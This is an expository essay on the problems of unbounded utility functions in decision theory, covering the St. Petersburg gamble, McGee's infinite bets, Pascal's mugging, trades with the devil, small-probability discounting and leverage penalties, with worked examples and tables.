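Countable dominance is the weakest assumption in the argument. The independence axiom already implies it for finitely many replacements, since we can make them one at a time. If we make only the first $n$ replacements in the table, the result differs from $G$ only in that a probability of $1/2^{n+1}$ has moved from $X_0$ to $X_n$. That is an improvement for every $n$, and in the example it is worth 0.25 for one replacement and about 9.6 for ten. But the probability that moves shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and once we have made all the replacements, the probabilities are the same as in $G$. Someone who rejects countable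 dominance can therefore say that infinitely many improvements needn't add up to an improvement. If she accepts it, she has to give up either the unlimited list of outcomes or the assumption that she can rank $G$.

Things get worse if outcomes can be both good and bad without limit. Take a gamble with utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected utility are

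$$\tfrac12-\tfrac34+\tfrac98-\tfrac{27}{16}+\dots$$

Pairing the terms from the start makes every pair negative, so the gamble is a mixture of prospects all worse than the status quo. But if the first term is set aside and the others are paired, every part is positive, and the same gamble is a mixture of prospects all better than the status quo. To avoid a contradiction, the chooser has to reject the principle that a mixture of prospects all better than some outcome must be better than that outcome. This principle is weaker than countable dominance and harder to give up.

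Using indifference does not help either. Suppose the utilities are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. If we pair the outcomes from the start, each pair is exactly as good as the status quo, so the whole gamble is too. But if we set the first outcome aside and pair the rest, those pairs are as good as the status quo and the first outcome is better, so the gamble is better than the status quo.

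A chooser might also treat all infinitely good gambles as equally good, which satisfies a version of countable dominance with "at least as good" in place of "better". Christiano ruled this out in a follow-up by adding transitivity and the assumption that a mixture of a better and a worse prospect falls strictly between them. If all infinitely good gambles are equal, a 50% chance of the St. Petersburg gamble, and otherwise nothing, is as good as the gamble itself, which violates that assumption.

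Christiano thought bounded utility was the easiest solution. He suggested that someone who can't accept it might do better to stop describing uncertainty with probabilities, which would be a much bigger change than giving up countable dominance.

### A ticket with no fair price

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) consider what a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble is worth to Lin, who values each extra dollar equally. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the ticket pays \$2 if that takes one toss, \$4 if it takes two, \$8 if it takes three, and so on. If the game were stopped after $n$ tosses, the ticket would be worth $n$ dollars, so the full game is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket isn't worth as much as something priceless, meaning something worth more than every finite sum, as true love might be. The ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so keeping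 true love is certain to turn out better than exchanging it for the ticket.

So no outcome has the same value as the ticket, and adding new outcomes can't change that. Any outcome we add is either no better than some finite sum, which makes it worse than the ticket, or better than all of them, which makes it better than the ticket. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of number we use for utilities.

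This also leads Lin to waste money. She owns ticket A. A stranger offers to exchange it for ticket B, which is for the same game with a different coin, and to add \$100. The tickets are equally good before either is resolved, so she spends \$50 on the trip to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that ticket B has paid \$16. Her unresolved ticket is worth more to her than \$116, so she refuses to trade. She would have refused whatever ticket B had paid, so the trip was certain to leave her with the same ticket and \$50 less than if she had stayed at home.

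Lin could try to plan ahead. Suppose the stranger offers to meet her, tell her what ticket A has paid, and then sell her ticket B for ticket A plus \$100. Lin knows she will accept the trade whatever ticket A has paid, because she will value any finite payout less than an unresolved ticket. But now, before she hears the result, she considers it a bad trade. So she pays \$50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have heard the result, kept ticket A and saved the money.

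Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many events must happen, and each has a positive probability. Under the principle, if B is at least as good as A given each event, and better given some of them, then B is better than A. Lin prefers B given any particular result for ticket A, and A given any particular result for ticket B. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

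Savage's own version, the Sure Thing Principle, applies to finite lists. A main argument for it is that people who violate it can end up following a plan that is certain to do worse than another available plan. Russell and Isaacs point out that this argument works just as well for infinite lists. Some philosophers reply that no rule of rationality links a person's choices at different times, so each of Lin's decisions can be rational even if together they lose her money. But that reply would also defend people who violate Savage's finite principle, so it doesn't support unbounded utility in particular.

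A lexical utility allows infinite value but can still satisfy the countable principle if each entry in its list is bounded, as in Russell's theorem. We then can't build a St. Petersburg gamble within any single entry.

### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that anyone with an unbounded utility function will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Trust in Bayes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the following bets on a fair coin tossed until it lands tails, with stakes in units of utility.

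| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 1/32 |

The list continues forever. Each bet is worth taking by itself, but someone who takes them all loses a net 1 no matter when the first tails comes. If it comes on toss 3, for example, she gains 9 on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3.

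Yudkowsky answers that the case has no best plan. Taking the first $n$ bets is good for every $n$, but taking one more is always better. The expected gain from the first $n$ bets approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows, while taking them all gives −1. So the right decision about the infinite list needn't be the limit of the right decisions about finite lists. He adds that bounding utility wouldn't remove such cases. If utility can't reach 1, we could offer someone a choice of 0.5 today, 0.75 tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on, and a person who always waited for more would never get anything.

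A commenter, Neel, correctly objected that McGee's trick fails with bounded utilities, because the expected utility of taking all the bets is then the limit of the expected utilities of taking the first $n$. In any given series of tosses, at most two bets matter, so the payoff from the first $n$ bets eventually stops changing as $n$ grows. Because the payoffs are bounded, their averages then converge to the average payoff of taking all the bets. Yudkowsky's example of endless waiting is a different problem. It involves no chance, and it arises because getting nothing is far from the limit of the rewards on offer.

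Yudkowsky also calculates that the odd-numbered bets have a total expected gain of 1/3 and the even-numbered ones 1/6, although taking all the bets loses 1. The 1/3 comes from grouping each bet's loss with its own gain. If we instead group each gain with the loss from the next odd-numbered bet, the total is −7/6. The odd-numbered bets have no definite expected utility, for the same reason as the gamble with payoffs of 1, −3, 9 and −27.

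The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offer the best defence against McGee. They argue that if there are infinitely many plans and each is worse than some other, we can't blame a person for choosing a plan that is worse than another. Russell and Isaacs accept this for McGee's bets, but it doesn't help Lin, who has only a few plans. The one she follows is certain to do worse than staying at home, and no other plan is certain to do better than staying at home.

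Yudkowsky's general answer to McGee was that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He says he would never decline more fun, however much he already had. Readers pointed out that this doesn't make his utility unbounded, since it could keep rising towards a limit without reaching it. His utility is unbounded only if, for every amount of fun, there is a larger amount such that he would prefer a 50% chance of it to the smaller amount for certain. This stronger condition is nearly the same as Christiano's assumption about outcomes.

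The slogan is a fair reply to anyone who wants to change our values to make the mathematics easier. But Christiano's proof shows that no ranking can combine these attitudes to ordinary gambles with countable dominance over every mixture. Anyone who keeps the attitudes has to change something else, and there are three main proposals.

### Admitting only finite expectations

One proposal drops the assumption that the chooser must rank every probability distribution over outcomes, and requires her to rank only those with finite expected utilities. These distributions can still have infinitely many outcomes if the probabilities fall fast enough. For example, suppose the probability of a utility of $2^n$ is $2/3^n$, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. These probabilities add up to 1, and the expected utility is 4/3 + 8/9 + 16/27 + …, which is 4.

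Any mixture of finitely many such prospects also has a finite expected utility, so the four axioms still apply. Countable dominance also holds whenever both mixtures are on the list, because we can then add up the components in any order. $G$ and the St. Petersburg gamble are not on the list. This is essentially Wakker's solution. It preserves multiplication by probabilities and makes sense of unbounded utility, so it is mathematically the neatest of the three.

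A chooser doesn't get to decide what her uncertainty is like. Suppose she expects an ordinary prospect but thinks there is a one in a billion chance that she will be offered a St. Petersburg gamble instead. A billionth of infinity is still infinite, so the whole prospect has infinite expected utility. To avoid this, she has to be certain that outcomes become unlikely fast enough as they get larger, though there doesn't have to be a largest possible outcome. Christiano doubted that our uncertainty about the number of future people meets this condition. He had already become unhappy with unbounded utility when he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress or the harm if unaligned AI took over.

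Restricting her to prospects with finitely many outcomes doesn't solve this. If the world has only finitely many possible outcomes, one is the best and one is the worst, so her utilities are bounded anyway. If there are infinitely many, she has to ignore all but finitely many of them whenever she evaluates a prospect. Christiano gave the example of parents deciding how to raise a child who might later face any of infinitely many choices. Each of the child's choices might have finitely many outcomes, but the parents' decision affects all of them.

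Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that the problem is unavoidable for one kind of ideal reasoner. AI theorists sometimes study agents that start with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express, and more to those with shorter programs. A hypothesis whose shortest program has $k$ binary digits gets a probability of very roughly $1/2^k$ or more. But short programs can describe enormous numbers. A program that calculates 3^^^3 needs perhaps a few hundred binary digits, so the hypothesis that 3^^^3 people are at stake gets a probability that is tiny but vastly greater than 1 in 3^^^3.

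As programs get longer, the largest numbers they can produce grow faster than any computable function, including $2^k$. So if the utility function is computable and unbounded, some hypotheses contribute more and more to the expected utility as we go down the list, and the sum does not converge. De Blanc showed that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities in this setting only if it is bounded. In 2009 he extended the result, with some further assumptions, to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly.

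The agent could make the sums converge by lowering the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the utility at stake. But her beliefs about the size of the universe would then depend on what she cares about, which is hard to justify as a view about evidence.

### Ranking by stochastic dominance

Another proposal allows every prospect but gives up countable dominance and completeness. It uses expected utility when that is finite and otherwise relies on stochastic dominance, which compares prospects by their chances of reaching each level of value.

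This settles several cases. The St. Petersburg gamble is better than a 50% chance of the same gamble, and adding one unit to every prize makes it better. It is also better than any certain finite amount, because it dominates a version that stops after $n$ tosses, which has an expected utility of $n$. Since stochastic dominance depends only on the final probability of each outcome, it can never make $G$ better than $G$.

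Neither rule ranks the gamble with payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on as better or worse than the status quo. This gap prevents other comparisons too. Suppose one option has a one in a million chance of this gamble, another has a two in a million chance, and both otherwise lead to ordinary outcomes. By independence, we can cancel the chance they share. That leaves an extra one in a million chance of the gamble on one side, which is enough to prevent any ranking, however much better the ordinary outcomes of one option are. A person who thinks her choices slightly affect the chances of unlimited good and unlimited harm could then rank very few of those choices.

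The proposal doesn't help Lin either. Her two tickets give her the same chance of winning any given prize, so stochastic dominance also ranks ticket B plus \$50 above ticket A, and she still sets out on her wasted trip.

Gambles with infinitely many outcomes also create a problem for adding utilities across people. In 2021 Zachary Goodsell used a version of the St. Petersburg gamble, in which the population grows instead of the prizes, to show that stochastic dominance conflicts with two principles about people. The first is impartiality, and the second says that two prospects are equally good overall if every possible person has the same chances of existing at each level of welfare under both. Harsanyi's argument for adding harms relied on a similar link between individual and overall prospects. His theorem covers a fixed, finite population, so Goodsell's result doesn't refute it, but the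 argument doesn't safely extend to gambles over an unlimited number of people.

### Infinite expected values

Ord's proposal gives the St. Petersburg gamble an infinite expected value that still behaves like a number. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones. We can write a hyperreal number as an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number that Ord calls $\omega$, and 2, 4, 6, … stands for $2\omega$. The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal number that its sequence of running totals stands for.

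The result depends on how we group the terms. If we go through the St. Petersburg gamble toss by toss, each possible length of the game contributes 1. The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, …, so the value is $\omega$. Ord instead goes through the possible utilities in order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Only the powers of two contribute anything, so the running totals are

$$0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 3,\ \dots$$

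This sequence stands for $\lfloor\log_2\omega\rfloor$, the logarithm of $\omega$ to base 2, rounded down. It is infinite but far smaller than $\omega$. After 1,024 terms, the running total is 1,024 by the first method and 10 by Ord's. Both methods describe the same gamble, so Ord has to choose between their values, and he adopts the smaller one.

A 50% chance of the gamble is now worth half as much as the gamble, unlike in calculations with ordinary infinity. But the continuity axiom fails. Suppose some outcome, such as an eternity in heaven, has the value $\omega$. Any positive real probability of it is worth more than the St. Petersburg gamble, so no mixture of heaven and nothing is exactly as good as the gamble. Ord thinks we could give up continuity or allow infinitesimal probabilities in the mixtures.

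Some sums have no clear value even with a fixed grouping. Two sequences stand for the same hyperreal number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and a rule called an ultrafilter determines which sets are large. For every set of positions, it counts either that set or the remaining positions as large, but not both. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one.

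For the gamble with payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, the running totals are 1/2, −1/4, 7/8, −13/16 and so on, alternating in sign. If the ultrafilter counts the set of positions with positive totals as large, the gamble is better than nothing, and otherwise it is worse. Whether the chooser should play would then depend on a choice of ultrafilter that means nothing to her. Ord prefers to accept only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter and to call the others indeterminate. That avoids the arbitrariness but leaves a gap in the same place as stochastic dominance.

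Ord also has to reject countable dominance, and he accepts Russell and Isaacs's point about prices. If a guaranteed outcome were worth $\lfloor\log_2\omega\rfloor$, a St. Petersburg ticket would be equally good under the theory, although the ticket is certain to pay less. His best guess is that when infinities are involved, we should stop expecting a prospect to be worth no more than its best possible result.

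There is a more basic conflict between multiplying by probabilities and multiplying utilities themselves. Let $v$ be the value of the St. Petersburg gamble. If the first toss lands heads, the player gets 2. If it lands tails, she has a 1/2 chance of 4, a 1/4 chance of 8 and so on, which is the original gamble with every utility doubled. If doubling every utility doubles the value, this remaining gamble is worth $2v$. Averaging over the first toss then gives

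$$v=\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac12\times 2v=1+v.$$

No real or hyperreal number equals itself plus 1. Ord's method keeps the averaging, so it values the doubled gamble at $2\lfloor\log_2\omega\rfloor-2$, which is two less than twice the original gamble's value. He suggests adding up the contributions in order of probability instead, from the worst results to the best, and hopes that both doubling and averaging would then work. Doubling would, but the calculation shows that averaging must fail whenever doubling works, for any finite or hyperreal value that depends only on the probability of each utility.

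## Tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes

Unbounded utilities cause trouble even in gambles with just two outcomes, when one outcome is extreme and very unlikely. Someone who wants to keep unbounded utilities therefore can't avoid the problem just by refusing to consider gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. He called this Pascal's mugging. Suppose the victim puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at 1 in 10^100, and would pay \$5 million to save one life. Five dollars is then worth a millionth of a life to her. If she multiplies the number of lives by that chance, with no limit on how much the lives can add up to, she should pay as soon as the threat covers more than 10^94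 people. 3^^^^3 is so much larger that she should still pay if she lowered the chance to 1 in 10^1,000,000.

She might answer that paying could just as easily cause a massacre. But the two chances would cancel out only if they were almost exactly equal. A difference of 1 in 10^1,000,000 between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3 deaths, would still far outweigh five dollars.

Someone with a bounded utility function can refuse to hand over her money. If no number of deaths is more than 10^15 times as bad as one, then a 10^−100 chance that the threat is carried out is at most as bad as a 10^−85 chance of one death.

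The argument works with promises as well as threats. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) supposes that the whole observable universe is worth 10^100 units of utility. Someone who maximises expected utility should then press a button that will almost certainly destroy everything, if it has a 1 in 10^23 chance of creating more than 10^123 units.

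### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas reach the same problem by small steps with known probabilities, so it remains even if nobody should believe the mugger. A dying person receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues with trades that each make the prize ten times larger and the chance of getting it 0.1% smaller. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and its owner dies that night.

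The table compares a chooser who maximises the expected number of years with one who gives $y$ years a utility of $y/(y+100)$, an invented function that never reaches 1.

| Trades | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years | Expected utility with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.9064 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.99402 |
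| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.99392 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^−22 | about 10^49,978 | 1.9 × 10^−22 |

The chooser with an unbounded utility function accepts every trade, while the chooser with a bounded one stops after five. She would refuse the sixth trade however many years it offered, because her current ticket has an expected utility of 0.994016. The next ticket works with probability 0.994015, and any number of years has a utility below 1, so its expected utility is less than 0.994015.

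Beckstead and Thomas generalise the story into a choice between three properties:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite payoff such that a gamble on it with that probability is better than the original payoff for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, some slight decrease is so important that no increase in a finite payoff can make up for it.
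- Non-transitivity: "better than" isn't transitive.

If a theory isn't timid, we can start with a guaranteed payoff, lower its probability slightly, make up for it with a larger payoff, and repeat this until the probability is as small as we like. Each prospect is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Under expected utility, the choice between timidity and recklessness is the choice between a bounded and an unbounded utility function. If utilities have no upper limit, then for any payoff $x$ and probability $p$, some payoff is more than $1/p$ times as good as $x$, and a probability $p$ of getting it is better than getting $x$ for certain. If utilities have an upper limit $B$, then a probability $p$ of $x$ is at least as good as a smaller probability $q$ of any payoff whenever $p\,u(x)\ge qB$. A lower limit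 has the same effect for harms. Someone whose utilities have no lower limit prefers a great deal of certain suffering to a tiny chance of sufficiently more suffering.

Abandoning expected utility theory doesn't necessarily help. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version, a function $r$ adjusts the probabilities to reflect the person's attitude to risk, so a chance $p$ of $y$ is worth $r(p)u(y)$. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this value still grows without limit if $u$ does.

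### The Lifespan Dilemma

Someone with an unbounded utility function can still refuse some of the devil's trades. Suppose each tenfold increase in lifespan adds one unit of utility, so that the ticket after $n$ trades has a utility of $n+1$ if it works. Its expected utility, $(n+1)\times0.999^n$, stops rising after about 1,000 trades, when the ticket has a 37% chance of working. She would then refuse the next trade, but she isn't timid, because the devil could get her to accept by offering a larger prize.

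Yudkowsky makes such an offer in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. You begin with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, you can have a 79.99992% chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years instead. Even if you value only the logarithm of your lifespan, this trade raises the value of surviving from ten billion to 10^(10^10), while reducing your chance of surviving by one part in a million. The next trade is free and again makes the old lifespan the exponent of the new one. After about 2.3 billion such trades, you have a 1 in 10^1000 chance of a lifespan that takes a tower of about 2.3 billion tens to write down.

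The dealer then offers to sell back the original gamble for another penny. Someone who liked each trade but prefers the original gamble to the result will pay. They end up with the gamble they started with and two cents less, like the non-transitive chooser on the chain from specks to torture.

Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who used it against unbounded utility. Dai noted that someone with an unbounded utility for lifespan would give up an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky split this exchange into a series of trades, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must also refuse a trade that looks excellent. He found the specks case obvious but said this one confused him.

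### What timidity and recklessness cost

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity with a series of changes to a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change gives the plan a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change multiplies the larger number of lives by ten and lowers the number saved in the unlikely case by only one. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid chooser who prefers the original plan to this one must object to some change along the way, although each seems clearly good.

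A limit on utility can also lead someone to choose a policy that will probably help no one. In another of their cases, everyone in Utopia has an excellent life and, according to historical records, so did people in the past. There is a slight chance that the records are forged and the past was terrible. If the records are accurate, the world is already close to the limit, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost no utility. It may therefore be better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if the records are forged than one that helps everyone alive only if they are accurate.

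Reckless choosers, on the other hand, have trouble with both the St. Petersburg gamble and infinite payoffs. Suppose that, however many happy years someone could have for certain, she would prefer a tiny chance of some large enough number of them. Then she should also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. So any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, beats every finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions against recklessness could be mistaken, because we don't grasp huge payoffs and may doubt, without realizing it, that the devil will keep his word.

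A higher limit on utility postpones the point at which the chooser refuses the devil, but it also makes her accept longer odds. If the best possible outcome is 10^15 times as good as one more year of life, she would give up a certain year for any chance of that outcome greater than 1 in 10^15.

### Staking a long and happy life

Robert Aumann argued in *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977) that utilities should be bounded. Daniel Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument. Let $l$ be a long and happy life and $d$ a much worse outcome, such as an early death. If utilities had no upper limit, then for every probability $\lambda$, however small, there would be a prize $c$ so good that a gamble giving $c$ with probability $\lambda$ and $d$ otherwise would be better than $l$. Aumann thought it very unreasonable to stake a long and happy life on such a gamble.

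Lehmann finds this convincing against unbounded utilities but says that it doesn't apply to infinite ones. If $l$ has infinite utility and nothing is better than $l$, there is no prize $c$ for which anyone would stake $l$. Aumann's argument then fails, because it requires that there is always a better outcome.

But an infinite value leads to other extreme gambles. In Lehmann's example, a patient can do nothing and die within weeks, or have surgery that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. If the long life is infinitely better than the extra weeks, surgery is the better choice at any chance of success, even one in 10^100. Lehmann thinks that a patient who chooses surgery at such odds isn't irrational, which seems plausible when the alternative is a few weeks of life. It is less plausible for someone with ten good years left, but if the long life is also infinitely better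 than those ten years, that person must take the same gamble.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to resist the mugger is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, and the philosopher Bradley Monton named it Nicolausian discounting.

The simplest version, which ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million. A sailor can hire a life jacket for \$1 or go without one and have a 1.6 in a million chance of drowning. If she counts drowning as equivalent to losing \$10 million, avoiding the risk is worth \$16 to her, so she hires the jacket. Now suppose she lists drowning in the morning and drowning in the afternoon as separate outcomes, each with a chance of 0.8 in a million. Both fall below the threshold, so she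 ignores them and doesn't hire the jacket, even though her total risk is the same. If the outcome can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value may have a probability of zero, and she would then ignore them all.

Combining risks also reverses the ranking. Suppose she makes 10,000 shorter trips, each with a 0.8 in a million chance of drowning without a jacket. She never hires a jacket if she decides trip by trip. But her total chance of drowning is about 0.8%, and avoiding that risk is worth nearly \$80,000 to her, so she pays \$10,000 for the jackets if she decides about all the trips at once.

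Beckstead and Thomas fix the first problem with what they call tail discounting. For each outcome, we consider the chance of a result at least that bad, or at least that good, instead of the outcome's own probability. If this chance is below the threshold, the outcome is in a tail of the distribution and is used only to break ties. The sailor can therefore no longer ignore the risk by dividing the day in two.

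She can still change her mind without learning anything about the danger. Suppose she will make the original trip only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, her chance of drowning is 0.8 in a million, so she plans to go without a jacket. After the coin lands heads, the chance is 1.6 in a million and she wants the jacket. This violates independence, because she stays at home on tails whatever she plans for heads.

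Tail discounting is also both timid and nearly reckless. If the threshold is 0.00001, a chance of 0.000011 still counts, so for any finite number of happy years you could have for certain, that chance of some larger number is better. But a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Schwitzgebel prefers a threshold with vague boundaries, below which we may disregard the theory's advice. That avoids an arbitrary line, but the sailor's trips still fall below the boundary individually and above it when she adds them up.

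### Penalties for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reply to the mugger, which later writers called a leverage penalty. If one person's decision affects 3^^^^3 people, almost everyone in that situation is affected by the decision rather than making it. So before looking at the evidence, you should assign a probability of at most about $1/N$ to being the person who decides the fate of $N$ others. Multiplying that probability by $N$ lives gives about one life, however large $N$ is. If the mugger's story was already very unlikely for other reasons, its expected value is much less than one life.

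This penalty depends only on how rare the victim's own position would be, whereas a penalty proportional to utility depends on her values.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that the penalty can make a person impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the victim assigns a probability of just 1 in 10^100 to the hypothesis that her senses are producing random noise. Then 10^20 bits of perception can favour his story over that hypothesis by a factor of at most about 10^100 × 2^(10^20). This is far smaller than 3^^^^3, so she would have to go on believing that she was seeing noise.

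Christiano objected that the penalty doesn't address the value of whole universes. If a universe can contain one decision that affects 3^^^3 people, it can also contain 3^^^3 people in ordinary situations, all deciding what to eat. Someone who thinks that people like her tend to choose as she does can then regard even her choice of sandwich as having enormous stakes, although her position isn't special. Whether she should count other people's similar choices this way is disputed, but the objection doesn't depend entirely on that, because we can still ask how large a risk of losing a small universe is worth taking for a larger one. Christiano thought some universes with 3^^^3 people were only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours, and he saw no reason why everyone had to give them a probability below 1 in 3^^^3.

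He thought a weaker assumption would deal with muggers. In a universe with 3^^^3 people, roughly that many might wrongly believe that everyone's fate depends on them. If they all paid, their combined losses would be comparable to what was really at stake. A policy of paying is therefore worthwhile only for people with ordinary, strong evidence that everyone's fate does depend on them. This seems a sensible way to treat muggers, but it doesn't determine how much better a vast universe is than a small one, as a limit on utility does.

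### Utility functions for realistic cases

The commenter who proposed 1 over Graham's number thought a utility function only needs to work in this world, where 3^^^^3 people can't exist. Approximations of this kind are common and useful. For ten specks, the bounded function in the earlier worked example gives almost the same result as ordinary multiplication, so a person who only dealt with ten specks could safely use either.

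The economist Mark Machina developed a precise version of local approximation in 1982, for choosers who violate independence. If such a person's preferences vary smoothly, then near any given prospect $F_0$ they look like those of someone who maximises expected utility. In symbols, if $V$ is the value she gives to a prospect, then for a nearby prospect $F$

$$V(F)-V(F_0)\approx \mathbb{E}_F[U(x;F_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[U(x;F_0)],$$

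where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average under $F$. The function $U(x;F_0)$ is her local utility function at $F_0$, and she may have a different one at another prospect.

For example, suppose she values a gamble in dollars at its average minus a thousandth of its variance. Near a certain \$100, her local utility for a prize of $x$ dollars is $x-(x-100)^2/1{,}000$. For a gamble that has a 1% chance of paying \$200 and otherwise pays \$100, the local function gives a value of 100.9, and the true value is 100.901. If the chance of \$200 is 50%, the local function gives 145 and the true value is 147.5. The error is larger because this gamble is further from the certain \$100.

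Machina considered probability distributions over prizes from 0 to some maximum $M$, as Charles-Cadogan (2026) notes in *Local Expected Utility on Hilbert Spaces*, which extends the approach to choices such as income over time. In the example, the rule makes sense for prizes from \$0 to \$500, where more money is always better. It can fail when a possible prize is outside that range, even if that prize is very unlikely. The rule gives a certain \$100 a value of 100, but \$100 plus a 1% chance of another \$2,000 a value of only 80.4. It counts the extra chance as a loss, even though the chance can't hurt her.

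The same thing happens with realistic choices. Suppose an engineer compares two designs. Design B is ordinarily better than design A by one unit of utility, but it adds a one in a billion chance of a catastrophe too large for her utility function to cover. Design B is better overall only if the catastrophe has a disutility of less than about a billion units. If she leaves the catastrophe out of the sum, she gives it zero weight and chooses B without considering how bad the catastrophe would be. She needs to decide whether its disutility is above or below about a billion units, but she doesn't need an exact figure.

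Schwitzgebel defends limited scope by treating formal decision theory as an optional tool. He notes that physicists haven't reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity and reasonably avoid applying both to every problem. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that any complete set of dispositions for the devil's trades will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, whether or not it has a formula behind it. Schwitzgebel answered that he needn't commit in advance, because the devil's appearance would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't say now what would be reasonable.

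That is a fair answer about the devil, but it doesn't help the engineer, who has to choose a design today. Christiano made a related point about impossible cases. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then learns that B can never happen, she no longer faces a contradiction in practice, but she still has reason to distrust the intuitions that led to it.

### A finite universe

Physics alone may make utilities bounded, because the part of the universe that we can affect may have only finitely many possible histories. But the bound may be too high to help. Suppose at most 10^60 years of happy life are possible, and a chooser values each year equally. She would still give up a guaranteed ten billion years for slightly more than a 1 in 10^50 chance of all 10^60.

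She would stop trading with the devil after 60 trades, with a 94% chance that her ticket works, because he multiplies the prize by ten each time and soon reaches the limit on years. A more patient devil could raise the prize by only 0.2% per trade. Each trade would still increase her expected years by about 0.1%, so she would accept about 69,000 trades before reaching the limit. Her chance of living would then be about 1 in 10^30.

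The specks problem also remains in a finite universe if that universe can hold 10^16 people, because their specks would add up to more harm than the torture.

The limit also holds only if our physics is right. Someone who gives any positive probability to a larger universe has to decide how much the outcomes there are worth, and Yudkowsky's mugger claims that his powers come from outside our universe.
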